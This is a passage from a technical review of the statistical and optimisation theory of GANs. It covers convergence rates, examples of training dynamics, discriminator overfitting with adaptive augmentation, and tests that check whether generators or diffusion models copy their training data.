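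For the most general version of their target, Stéphanovitch and colleagues use discriminators that cannot be computed in practice. To replace them with computable networks, they assume that g is one-to-one and never flattens its input, so the data lie on a smooth surface without corners or self-intersections, and the density on that surface is bounded away from zero. Under these conditions, a single GAN achieves the optimal rate for all γ between 1 and β + 1.

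This rests on an inequality that lets a weak distance control a strong one. Write d_γ for the IPM with test functions of smoothness γ. If both the target and the generator meet the conditions, then

d_γ(μ, ν) ≤ C · d_(β+1)(μ, ν)^((β+γ)/(2β+1)),

up to logarithms. Training can therefore use very smooth discriminators, which are easier to estimate with, and still guarantee a small Wasserstein distance. When β + 1 is below d*/2, for example, the optimal rate for the weak distance is n^(−(2β+1)/(2β+d*)). Raising it to the power (β+γ)/(2β+1) gives exactly the optimal rate for d_γ.

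The inequality does not hold for arbitrary distributions. Very smooth functions can have almost the same averages under a smooth density and a fine grid of points, even though the two distributions are much further apart in Wasserstein distance. As with Bai and colleagues' guarantees, a weak discriminator is reliable because the generator is restricted.

The conditions also exclude targets made of separate modes with empty space between them, which is the setting in which people usually worry about mode collapse. In one paper, the target is the image of a torus under a continuous map, so it must be connected. Belomestny and colleagues assume that the target has positive density on the whole cube, which also excludes gaps. The fast rates in these two papers therefore don't apply to a distribution with ten separate clusters, like the one used to compare the five imagined generators.

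### The rates side by side

In the table, each IPM uses test functions of smoothness γ, and β is always the smoothness of the target. Where a rate has two parts, the larger one applies. The example exponents are for β = 10, γ = 1 and a dimension (d or d*) of 20. The rates omit logarithmic factors and optimisation errors.

| Result | Target | Distance | Rate | Example exponent | Minimax for such targets? | Does replay match it? |
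|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions*, main theorem | Any distribution on the unit cube | IPM | n^(−γ/d) or n^(−1/2) | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| The same work, low-dimensional version | Any distribution on a set of dimension d*, without noise | IPM | n^(−γ/d*) or n^(−1/2) | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and co-authors (2020) | Smooth density with convex support | IPM | n^(−γ/(2γ+d)) or n^(−(β+1)/(2(β+1)+d)) | 0.045 | No | Yes, in the example |
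| Liang, raw training data | Smooth density | IPM | n^(−γ/d) or n^(−1/2) | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| Liang, smoothed training data | Smooth density | IPM | n^(−(β+γ)/(2β+d)) or n^(−1/2) | 0.275 | Yes | No, if γ < d/2 |
| Belomestny and colleagues | Smooth invertible map of uniform noise | Jensen-Shannon | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Chae (2022) | Smooth map of d*-dimensional noise | Wasserstein | n^(−β/(2β+d*)) | 0.25 | No | No, in the example |
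| Stéphanovitch and colleagues | Smooth map from a d*-dimensional torus | IPM, 1 ≤ γ ≤ β + 1 | n^(−(β+γ)/(2β+d*)) or n^(−1/2) | 0.275 | Yes | No, in the example |

The exponent of 0.5 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence is not comparable with the others, because this divergence behaves like a squared distance. Replay also has no single rate over all smooth maps of low-dimensional noise, because such a map could send all the noise to one point, which could be learned from a single training example. The entries for Chae and for Stéphanovitch and colleagues therefore refer to targets that spread their mass evenly over all d* dimensions.

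### Training and dependent data

All these rates assume a generator that solves the finite-sample problem to within an error η. *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* warns that η may grow with the networks and the training set, so the network sizes that give the best statistical bound may not be the best in practice. The paper also requires a discriminator with a bounded Lipschitz constant. It acknowledges that this is hard to enforce and leaves the usual substitutes, such as penalties on the discriminator's gradient, to future research. Proofs about the training algorithm itself need different methods.

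The theorems also assume that the training examples are independent. For a target with β above d/2, Belomestny and colleagues' rate is faster than the n^(−1/2) that Kühl and Gottschalk obtained for dependent data. The faster rate relies on the noise in the score shrinking near the solution, and a similar improvement for dependent data would require showing this without assuming independence.

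## What gradient training is known to learn

The convergence rates above hold for a generator whose training score is within η of the best possible, but they do not bound η. Even measuring η is hard, because it depends on the best discriminator and a training run only has the current one. A proof that the exact solution is close to the target doesn't show that alternating updates get near that solution.

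### A game that never settles

A small Wasserstein GAN shows how alternating updates can fail. The target always produces the number 0, the generator always produces the number x, and the discriminator is f(t) = −yt, with a single weight y. The score f(0) − f(x) equals xy. Generator updates change x to lower the score, and discriminator updates change y to raise it. If y is limited to values between −1 and 1, the maximum score over y is |x|, which is the Wasserstein distance, so the exact solution is x = 0.

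Suppose training starts at x = 1 and y = 0 and uses a step size of 1. In each round, the discriminator adds x to y, and then the generator subtracts the new y from x.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The generator reaches the target in round 1, but the discriminator still has its earlier slope, which pushes the generator past the target. After six rounds, both are back where they started. Smaller steps only slow the cycle, which takes about 63 rounds with a step size of 0.1. If both networks update at the same time instead of taking turns, they spiral outwards.

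*SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2019) mentions remedies for games of this kind. One is the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. With a step size of 0.5, the trial step from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.5), and the actual step leads to (0.75, 0.5). Each round shrinks the distance from the solution by about 10%.

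Another remedy is to penalise the discriminator. If the score is xy − y²/2, the discriminator's best reply to x is y = x, and the generator then minimises x²/2. If the discriminator always plays its best reply, gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 halves x at each step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

No remedy of this kind can work for all networks, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Lei and colleagues consider games that are still linear in y but apply ReLUs to x. They prove that deciding whether such a game has a stationary point, where both gradients vanish, is NP-hard. Positive results therefore need assumptions about the networks or the target.

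For general architectures, most proofs concern local convergence, according to *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025). These proofs show that training settles if both networks start close enough to a solution, but not that it ever gets that close. The same paper proves that training with a relativistic loss, which compares real and generated scores directly as Lin and colleagues' loss does, fails to converge for some targets, including those that approach a single point. In the one-number example, this loss produces the same cycle near the solution at half the speed. To address this, the paper penalises the discriminator's steepness, as Lin and colleagues also do.

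### Gaussian data and a linear generator

Standard training can fail even on Gaussian data. Feizi, Farnia and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding GANs*, drew 100,000 samples from a 32-dimensional Gaussian and trained Wasserstein GANs on them, using either clipped weights or a gradient penalty. The generator and discriminator each had three hidden layers of 64 units. Some runs oscillated, and others settled on a wrong covariance that depended on the initial weights. In most cases, the error was not approaching zero after 20,000 passes through the data. A linear generator is enough to produce a Gaussian, and using one stopped the oscillation in the runs with a gradient penalty, but training still ended at different bad solutions.

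Feizi and colleagues then designed both networks for the problem, with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator. In one dimension, let v be the variance of the training data and u the variance of the generated data. The discriminator has one positive parameter a, and the score is

(1 − a)v + (1 − 1/a)u.

The best choice is a = √(u/v), which gives a score of (√v − √u)², the squared difference between the standard deviations. For standard deviations of 2 and 1, a is ½ and the score is 1. For two Gaussians with mean zero, the score is the square of W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. W₂ is never smaller than W.

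For d-dimensional data, the exact solution reproduces the covariance of the training data, or its leading principal components if the noise has fewer coordinates than the data. When the noise and data have the same number of coordinates, the squared W₂ distance from the target is of order √(d/n), up to logarithms. For d = 32 and n = 100,000, that is about 0.018, ignoring constants. With an unrestricted discriminator, the rate is n^(−2/d), or 0.49 for the same d and n, even if the generator has only one adjustable parameter, so restricting the generator is not enough to make the score accurate.

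Gradient training is more stable here than in the xy game because the score is curved in a, which damps the cycling. Feizi and colleagues prove that when the noise has as many coordinates as the data, alternating updates to the covariance matrices themselves converge from any full-rank start. For updates to the networks' weights, the proof also requires the data's covariance to be the identity. Neither theorem bounds the number of steps.

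The guarantee fails when the noise has fewer coordinates than the data, however many steps the generator and discriminator take per round. The objective requires both networks to use the same subspace, but gradient steps never leave the subspace of the initial weights. Feizi and colleagues propose finding the subspace by a separate optimisation, then training both networks within it.

Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, describe training from start to finish for a related model with a low-dimensional signal. Each update uses one new real sample, so training never reuses data. They track how well the generator's and discriminator's directions align with the signal's true directions. Over a number of steps proportional to d, these alignments follow a deterministic differential equation, with an error that shrinks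 like 1/√d.

The equation predicts that training cannot start to learn directions whose signal is too weak, and that a signal that is too strong can make the correct solution unstable. It also predicts that if the generator assumes too little variance in the latent factors, training can settle in a state where the generator is only partly aligned with them.

A perfectly aligned generator can still have the wrong covariance, because the variances of the latent factors are fixed before training. The quadratic discriminator also responds only to second moments (averages of products of two coordinates), so training is the same for two targets with different clusters but the same second moments. Bond and Doğan present their mechanisms as hypotheses for deeper networks.

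### One nonlinear layer

Lei and colleagues extended the analysis to generators of the form G(z) = φ(Az), where A is a matrix and φ is a known function applied to each coordinate. The target has the same form with an unknown matrix A⋆. Their discriminator is xᵀVx with a penalty of half the squared size of V. Its best reply is the difference between the second-moment matrices of the real and generated data, so the generator has to minimise

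½ ‖E[xxᵀ] − E[φ(Az)φ(Az)ᵀ]‖²,

where the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries.

Second moments determine the whole distribution in this model. Az is Gaussian with covariance AAᵀ, so recovering AAᵀ is enough. If the rows of A have length 1, the average product of two output coordinates depends only on the cosine of the angle between their rows. For an odd, increasing function such as tanh, this average increases with the cosine, so it determines the angle. An earlier stage of training, with a simpler discriminator, learns the lengths of the rows.

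The algorithm draws m fresh noise vectors in each round and takes one discriminator step of size 1, which lands exactly on the best reply. It then takes a small generator step with some added noise and restores the known row lengths. Lei and colleagues prove that AAᵀ ends up within order ε of A⋆A⋆ᵀ after a polynomial number of rounds, provided that

n ≥ d⁵/ε² and m ≥ d⁵/ε,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Because φ is 1-Lipschitz, this puts the generated distribution within order d^(1/4)√ε of the target in W₂.

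The batches have to be large because the average over noise vectors is inside a square. Squaring a noisy average adds its variance to the result, and this variance depends on A, so small batches pull the generator towards the wrong answer.

For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 3 × 10¹⁹ images and batches of 3 × 10¹⁸ noise vectors. This bound is probably very pessimistic. In experiments with 3, 5 or 7 output coordinates and 500 to 10,000 samples, training converged to the right generator from every random start. But the sample bound also requires φ to be smooth and odd, apart from an added constant, which excludes ReLUs. The discriminator is also always at its best reply to the generator, which reduces the game to an ordinary minimisation problem and avoids the difficulty in the xy example.

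### Building images up by resolution

As Chen and colleagues point out, polynomial-time results like this one don't cover ReLU generators with more than one hidden layer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2021), in *Forward Super-Resolution*, go beyond one layer by assuming that the target images come from an unknown ReLU network of constant depth, whose hidden layers correspond to increasing resolutions. A linear map turns the first hidden layer into a coarse version of the image, the next layer into a finer version, and so on. Training examples include the image at every resolution.

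They also assume that each small patch of an image uses only a few of the many available features, such as edges and colours, and that two given features rarely occur in the same patch. Features in different patches may depend on each other in any way, so the overall layout of the image can be complicated.

Training first makes a rough estimate of the output features from the covariance of image patches, then learns one resolution at a time. At the coarsest level, one discriminator checks how often and how strongly each feature is active, and another checks pairs of features. These checks are enough because the activations come from a Gaussian, which is determined by its pairwise correlations. At finer levels, the discriminator compares a patch with the coarser patches that produced it, so it can detect when the generator adds different detail to a coarse patch than the target would. Training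 against another discriminator refines the output features.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, with high probability, this procedure brings the generator within ε of the target in W₂. Both the number of samples and the computing time are polynomial in 1/ε and the number of values in a patch. They don't state the exponents, and the theorem holds only for sufficiently large patches, so it can't be used to estimate how many samples or how much computing time a real dataset would require.

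Chen and colleagues' pseudorandom generators also have constant depth, but they don't contradict this theorem. Allen-Zhu and Li analyse one particular training process, in which the coarse images and sparse features reveal each layer in turn. They don't claim that every generator with a good score is close to the target.

An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li gives the assumptions some support. When they trained a DCGAN on photographs of churches at several resolutions, its hidden activations became sparse without any penalty to encourage this. Moments within patches also began to match those of the real images after about ten passes through the data. Trained generators can therefore develop such a structure, but the experiment doesn't show that a network of this kind produces the distribution of real photographs. Allen-Zhu and Li leave open how to analyse training with a single discriminator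 throughout.

### Stopping before the training set takes over

A sufficiently flexible GAN reproduces the training set if training runs to the end, so it has to come closest to the target distribution before then. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, calculate how close it can get. They replace the generator with a density ν_t on the unit cube, which training can raise or lower at every point. The discriminator is a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Its inner weights stay fixed at random values, and training adjusts only the output weights, with a penalty on their squared size.

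In the simpler version, the discriminator learns so fast that it is always at its best reply. The density then changes at the rate

dν_t/dt = K(μ̂ − ν_t),

where K is a smoothing operation determined by the neurons. One can break the difference between μ̂ and ν_t into patterns, from broad variations across the cube to fine detail. K multiplies each pattern by a number λ between 0 and 1, which is much smaller for fine patterns. The mismatch in each pattern therefore shrinks like e^(−λt), and training corrects broad differences long before fine ones.

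This order is useful because sampling distorts fine patterns far more than broad ones. Suppose a broad pattern with λ = 0.5 has strength 1 in the target and 1.01 in the training set. A fine pattern with λ = 0.001 is absent from the target but has strength 1 in the training set, because the training images are isolated points. If the model starts with both patterns at zero, then by time 10 the broad one has reached 1.003 and the fine one 0.01, both close to the target. By time 5,000 they have reached 1.01 and 0.99, so the model has learned the gaps between the training images.

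To turn this into a bound, Yang and E compare the actual run with an imaginary one that trains on μ itself. The two runs drift apart no faster than the largest difference that a single neuron can find between μ and μ̂. With probability 1 − δ, this is at most C/√n, where C = 4√(2 log 2d) + √(2 log(2/δ)). The imaginary run approaches the target at least as fast as B/√t, where B measures how much output weight the neurons need to build the initial error μ − ν₀. Since √d is the diagonal of the cube, the result is

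W₂(μ, ν_t) ≤ √d · (B/√t + Ct/√n),

after a projection that makes ν_t a valid density. The best stopping time grows like n^(1/3), and the error then falls like n^(−1/6). Halving the error takes 64 times as many examples in any dimension, whereas replay would need about 2^d times as many. Arora and colleagues had treated a discriminator's insensitivity to the difference between μ and μ̂ as a weakness, because it can hide a lack of diversity. For Yang and E it is an advantage, since it keeps the actual run close to the imaginary one.

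The bound is much weaker than its rate suggests. For d = 3,072, n = 50,000, B = 1 and 99% confidence, C is about 20 and the best stopping time is about 3. The bound is then 84% of the cube's diagonal, the largest possible distance between two distributions. Reducing it to 10% would take about 18 billion images.

B could also be far larger than 1. Yang and E consider a finite B a weak condition, because densities that satisfy it can approximate any other density. But a closer approximation may need a much larger B, and images that lie exactly on a thin surface have no density. The rate can beat the minimax rate for arbitrary distributions because the condition excludes the hardest ones.

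If training continues forever, ν_t converges to μ̂. Early stopping therefore regularises the model by limiting how much of the sampling error it fits, without changing the objective.

Yang and E also study a discriminator that learns at the same speed as the density and is penalised only on its output values. Solving this game exactly would be useless because, in three or more dimensions, an unrestricted discriminator can form ever higher spikes at the training images, which makes the score infinite for every distribution except μ̂. Several common gradient penalties have the same problem.

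But the spikes take time to form. When the run trains on μ, the mismatch x in each pattern obeys the equation of a damped spring,

x″ + cλx′ + λx = 0,

where c is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, each pattern would oscillate forever, as in the xy game. For c up to √2, stopping at a time proportional to n^(1/4) gives an error that falls like n^(−1/8). An unfinished run can therefore be close to the target even when the exact solution is a copy of the training set.

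For a GAN with an actual generator, this account is only a heuristic. The generator's gradients on μ and μ̂ still differ by order 1/√n, which suggests the same slow drift. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) adds that the generator should dampen the sampling error a second time. But the score isn't convex in the generator, so the proof doesn't apply. A generator also has to move its samples continuously through image space, while the density model can remove probability in one place and create it in another.

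### Recent proofs that stop short of training

Some recent theorems bound the distance to the target but leave the optimisation error unknown. *Learning Brenier Potentials with Convex Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, as n grows, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target is eventually at most the training error plus 2ε, where ε depends on the choice of networks. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* describes complete analyses, including the training algorithm, for regression and for a method of solving differential equations, but its GAN bound still contains the optimisation error η.

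*Dictionary-Transform Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) shows that, for a linear generator, the equilibria of the game on n samples converge to those of the game on the full distributions. This doesn't imply that gradient steps find either set of equilibria. *On gradient descent-ascent flows in metric spaces* (2025) proves that a continuous form of training converges exponentially fast if the score is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. The xy game doesn't meet this condition, and neither do the scores of ordinary GANs as functions of their weights.

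### Where practice differs from the theorems

None of these theorems covers a GAN as engineers usually train one.

| Common practice | Closest theoretical setting |
|---|---|
| All layers of a deep generator learn together | Allen-Zhu and Li train one resolution at a time |
| One deep discriminator learns all its layers throughout training | Allen-Zhu and Li switch between specially designed discriminators, and Yang and E train only the output weights |
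| The discriminator takes one or a few steps per round and lags behind its best reply | Yang and E allow a lag, but without a generator network and in continuous time |
| Small batches, such as 64 images | Bond and Doğan use single samples, but with a linear generator and no reuse of data |
| Logarithmic or relativistic losses | Local convergence results only |
| Adaptive step sizes, as in the Adam optimiser | The theorems use plain gradient steps or continuous-time versions of them |

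Another large difference is the target distribution. Lei et al. and Allen-Zhu and Li both train nonlinear generators, but they assume that the target comes from a network of the same form as the generator. Nobody knows whether any practical generator can produce the distribution of real photographs exactly. If none can, these theorems don't predict whether training will find a close approximation or leave out whole modes.

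## Copying and overfitting the training sample

A GAN can also fit its training images too closely, in three ways. The discriminator can memorise the real images, so its scores no longer depend on what real images have in common. The generator can produce samples that lie slightly nearer to the training images than to other real images, although none is a copy. Or the generator can reproduce training images. People call all three overfitting, but a discriminator can memorise its data while the generator copies nothing, and a test that detects whether samples lie nearer to the training images may be of little use for detecting copies.

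### A discriminator that memorises

During training, the discriminator receives the same n real images repeatedly, while the generated images are always new. If n is small, it can learn to recognise the individual training images. It then gives low scores to everything else, including real images outside the training set, so even a flawless new photograph from the generator would score low. The gradient no longer points towards realistic images, the samples get worse, and the discriminator separates them from the training images even more confidently.

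In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. Every run began the same way, but the FID eventually stopped improving and began to rise, sooner with fewer images. Meanwhile, the discriminator's outputs for held-out photographs grew closer to its outputs for generated faces.

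The theorems on sample complexity suggest using a smaller discriminator. When Karras and colleagues tried this, the results generally got worse and the discriminator still overfitted. They had more success with augmentation, which means randomly distorting images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. Augmenting only the training images would teach the generator to produce distorted images, so they distorted both real and generated images before passing them to the discriminator. The generator then had to produce images that, once distorted, matched the distribution of distorted training images.

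A generator can still learn the original distribution when the discriminator sees only randomly altered images. Suppose each image is rotated with probability p, by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees chosen at random. If p = 0.8 and all real faces are upright, 40% of them reach the discriminator upright and 20% at each of the other angles. The generator has to produce upright faces to match these proportions. If p = 1, all four angles are equally common whichever way up the generator's faces are, so the score doesn't favour upright ones. In practice, the generated faces were always upright when p was below about 0.85.

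The best augmentation probability, p, depends on the size of the dataset and changes during training, so adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) adjusts it automatically. ADA tracks the average sign of the discriminator's output on training images, which is 0 if half of the outputs are positive and 1 if all of them are. When the average exceeds 0.6, meaning that more than 80% of training images get a positive output, ADA raises p. Otherwise it lowers p.

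| Training faces | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 10,000 | 30.74 | 8.13 |
| 30,000 | 12.31 | 5.46 |
| 70,000 | 5.28 | 4.30 |
| 140,000 (with mirror images) | 3.71 | 3.81 |

ADA with 5,000 faces did slightly better than ordinary training with 30,000, but it no longer helped with 140,000. On CIFAR-10, ADA and some tuning reduced the best published FID from 5.59 to 2.42, which suggests that even 50,000 small images were too few for ordinary training.

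These scores don't show whether the generators copied their training images. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that replays its training subset, and with 1,000 training faces, ADA only matched that FID. They concluded that FID could no longer distinguish the two.

*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still presents ADA as a remedy for discriminator overfitting. The steepness penalties in newer designs, such as Lin and colleagues', mainly stabilise training, but they also penalise the discriminator for scoring a training image much higher than a nearly identical image.

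A discriminator that memorises the training data can even drive the samples away from it. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) describes GANs trained on a mixture of three Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions. With smaller training sets, the GANs generated samples farther from the training data, rather than the closer copies one might expect.

### Comparing distances to the training set

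To look for copying in the generator itself, one needs to know how close new real images come to the training set. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, proposed a test that uses the training images, a held-out set of real images and a batch of generated ones. (The birthday paradox test compares generated images only with one another, so it can't detect copying.)

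The test measures how far each held-out image and each generated image is from its nearest training image. Let Δ be the probability that a random generated image is farther from the training set than a random held-out image is. If the generated and true distributions are equal (ν = μ), then Δ = ½. If the generator copies training images, its samples tend to be closer to the training set than held-out images are, and Δ falls below ½.

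One estimates Δ by comparing every generated image with every held-out image. For example, if three generated images have distances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and two held-out images have distances 0.4 and 0.8, the generated image is farther in three of the six comparisons, so the estimate is exactly ½. With k generated and m held-out images, let U be the number of comparisons in which the generated image is farther. The test statistic is

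Z_U = (U − km/2) / √(km(k + m + 1)/12),

which approximately follows a standard normal distribution if ν = μ. Meehan and colleagues interpret a strongly negative Z_U as copying and a strongly positive one as underfitting.

A generator may copy in one region and produce poor images in another, and the two effects can cancel out. The full test therefore groups the images into clusters, calculates Z_U in each and takes a weighted average, called C_T. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that a generator could copy in regions that these clusters do not isolate. It offers a different method guaranteed to find copying if there is enough data.

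When Meehan and colleagues made a simple model replay its two-dimensional training data, C_T changed sharply, but FID and precision-recall curves hardly moved. They also tested BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, on three classes: coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. C_T was well below zero for most settings, which means the samples were closer to the training images than held-out photographs were. But each class had only 50 held-out images, enough for three clusters. Two of the clusters they present as examples of copying have Z_U values of −1.46 and −1.00. A standard normal variable falls below these values 7% and 16% of the time.

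### How a model can fail the test without seeing the data

In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a target Gaussian with ten independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. They then drew 500 points from each of four models. Three of the models sample from a Gaussian with standard deviation s and never use the training set. The fourth copies 20% of its samples from the training set, adding a little noise. The average distance from a held-out point to the nearest training point is 2.14.

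| Model | p-value of the permutation test | Z_U | Average distance from a sample to the nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too concentrated (s = 0.7) | 0.91 | −9.8 | 1.77 |
| Same distribution as the target (s = 1.0) | 0.74 | +0.7 | 2.18 |
| Too spread out (s = 1.3) | 0.79 | +10.3 | 2.69 |
| Copies a fifth of its samples (s = 1.0 for the rest) | 0.0005 | −3.7 | 1.80 |

Z_U indicates copying by far the most strongly for the model with s = 0.7, although that model can't have copied anything. Its samples lie close to the centre of the distribution, so they are closer to all real points, whether or not those are in the training set. A generated point is farther from the training set than a held-out point in only about 26% of comparisons. For the model that does copy, this happens in about 41% of comparisons, because four fifths of its samples are ordinary. The generator that always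 outputs the origin would also wrongly appear to copy, since its output was closer to a high-dimensional Gaussian's training set than fresh draws were.

The test correctly detects that generated points have different distances to the training set from real ones, but this difference does not show that the model copied. The same problem weakens the evidence about BigGAN. Meehan and colleagues varied its "truncation", which redraws any noise value beyond a threshold. A low threshold concentrates the samples on typical images and reduces their variety, much like choosing s below 1. C_T approached zero only when the threshold was near its maximum, as expected if concentration contributed to the result.

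### Swapping the labels

Majhi and Bagchi's alternative uses the same three sets of images but asks whether the generator treats its training images differently from other real images. They start with equally many training and held-out images and choose any statistic that measures how much more the samples resemble the training images. They then pool the real images, randomly relabel half of them as "training" and recalculate the statistic. After doing this B times, they calculate the p-value

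p = (1 + number of relabellings with a statistic at least as large as the original) / (1 + B).

If the training images are a random half of the pool and the model never used them, the true labels are one more random labelling. The original statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, so p falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of images and any statistic. The concentrated Gaussian model passes because its samples are as close to the held-out points as to the training points.

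A developer can get this guarantee by setting the held-out images aside at random before training, because images from another source may differ from the training images for reasons unrelated to copying.

A low p-value shows that the samples depend on which images were in the training set, but whether this means copying depends on the statistic used. The nearest-neighbour fraction is the share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image. It can reveal that samples tend to be closer to the training images even if none is a copy. The near-duplicate count is the number of samples within a small distance r₀ of a training image, minus the number within r₀ of a held-out image. Majhi and Bagchi set r₀ to a quarter of the typical distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour.

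They compared these statistics on small image generators trained on CIFAR-10, including 24 that made essentially no copies. The nearest-neighbour fraction gave a p-value below 0.05 for seven of the 24, while the near-duplicate count did so for none. Both detected all four models that copied heavily. Z_U, compared with a normal distribution as Meehan and colleagues intended, flagged ten of the 24.

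Z_U can also miss copying. For one GAN, it averaged +14.8 over random relabellings because the GAN's samples were farther from all real images than real images are from one another. Even a fair amount of copying could then leave Z_U positive.

The near-duplicate count is sensitive as well as specific. When Majhi and Bagchi replaced 10 of a diffusion model's 500 samples with slightly noisy copies of training images, the count detected them in all five repetitions. The nearest-neighbour fraction needed about 50 copies to detect copying.

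### Small GANs and diffusion models compared

Majhi and Bagchi counted a sample as a copy if it was within r₀ of a training image. Seven of the 24 models that did not copy were GANs. They drew 500 samples from each and compared them with diffusion models trained on subsets of the same dataset. The p-values are for the nearest-neighbour fraction.

| Training images | GAN: copies | GAN: p-value | Diffusion: copies | Diffusion: p-value |
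|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.011 | Not trained | Not trained |
| 100 | 0 | 0.111 | 483 | 0.0005 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.064 | 401 | 0.0005 |
| 200, second run | 0 | 0.501 | 394 | 0.0005 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.830 | 103 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.163 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.32 |

The GAN trained on 50 images showed a clear bias towards them, with 83.6% of its 500 samples nearer to a training image than to any held-out image (permutation test, p = 0.011). Many of the samples must share the same nearest image. The test accounts for this, so its p-value is far higher than it would be if the samples were independent.

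With no copies found among 500 samples, the copying rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Even so, the diffusion models copied far more often. The first model trained on 200 images produced 401 copies of 128 different training images.

The GAN's generator had 1.2 million parameters, in principle enough to store its training data, since 50 CIFAR-10 images consist of 153,600 numbers and 200 images consist of 614,400. But the diffusion model had 3.9 million parameters, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

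### What the two objectives ask for

Training a diffusion model means adding random noise to an image x and having the network estimate the original from the noisy version y. Leaving aside a rescaling of the images, the best estimate for a finite training set is a weighted average of the training images,

x̂(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / (2σ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that there are only two training "images", the numbers 0 and 1, and that y = 0.6. If σ = 1, both have similar weights and the estimate is 0.525. If σ = 0.1, the weight of 1 is about 22,000 times that of 0 and the estimate is 0.99995. Generation reduces the noise step by step, so a network that computed these averages exactly would almost always end at a training image.

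The generator of a GAN never receives a training image, only the discriminator's gradient at its own samples. Majhi and Bagchi argue that the adversarial objective requires only that distributions match, so it does not force a generator to match images pixel by pixel.

This argument is incomplete, because a GAN's exact solution against an unrestricted discriminator is also a copy of the training set. The difference must lie in how training approaches that solution. In a diffusion model, each training image directly determines what the network should output near it. A GAN's generator can learn to copy only if the discriminator learns to distinguish copies from close imitations and then gives the generator a useful gradient. Karras and colleagues' experiments suggest that a discriminator that has memorised its data tends to give gradients that are not useful.

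Diffusion models don't usually reach their exact solution either. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained them on 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces. Sample quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of images. Copying began after around 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 10 million for 32,768. With training sets this large, training can easily stop after quality reaches its best level and before copying begins. The number of steps before copying was still proportional to the number of images when every step used the whole training set, so the delay doesn't simply reflect how often the network had processed each image.

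Majhi and Bagchi's results fit this pattern. Their diffusion models trained on 1,000 images made two and six copies after 100,000 steps, and another made 24 after 300,000 steps.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider this slow onset, combined with early stopping, enough to explain why large diffusion models mostly don't copy. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, larger models began to memorise sooner. The FID against training images stayed nearly equal to the FID against test images throughout, even as the models went from generating new images to generating copies. A good FID on held-out data is therefore no evidence of originality for diffusion models or GANs.

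Large diffusion models can still copy particular images. Majhi and Bagchi gave Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used text-to-image model, 1,826 prompts known to trigger memorised images. Only 39 of the results were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced just five of the 61 images the prompts targeted. When Majhi and Bagchi compared features designed for copy detection instead of pixels, they found significant reproduction of 36 of the 61. Most of this copying concerned the layout of the picture. A pixel-based count of zero, like the one for the small GANs, could miss such copying.

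### GANs that did copy

Larger GANs can produce pixel-level copies too. In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 in the usual way on subsets of 200 to 30,000 images from collections of bedrooms, flowers and CelebA faces. They generated 1,024 images of 128 by 128 pixels from each trained model and found the nearest training image to each. A sample counted as a copy if its pixel distance to that image was below a fixed threshold, set as high as possible while people would still see the two as the same image.

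BigGAN and StyleGAN2 both produced almost exact copies when the training set was small, and the share of copies fell roughly exponentially as the set grew. The supplement, *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), reports that with 1,000 flower photographs and a somewhat looser threshold, 89.75% of BigGAN's samples and 63.08% of StyleGAN2's counted as copies. Majhi and Bagchi's GAN trained on 1,000 images produced no copies.

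The two studies define copies differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Feng and colleagues chose pixel distance because it is strict. It can miss a copy that has been slightly shifted or recoloured, so it tends to undercount copies. In the supplement, they instead matched images by the features of an image classifier, and a human rater rejected about 60% of the matches for BigGAN and 94% of those for StyleGAN2.

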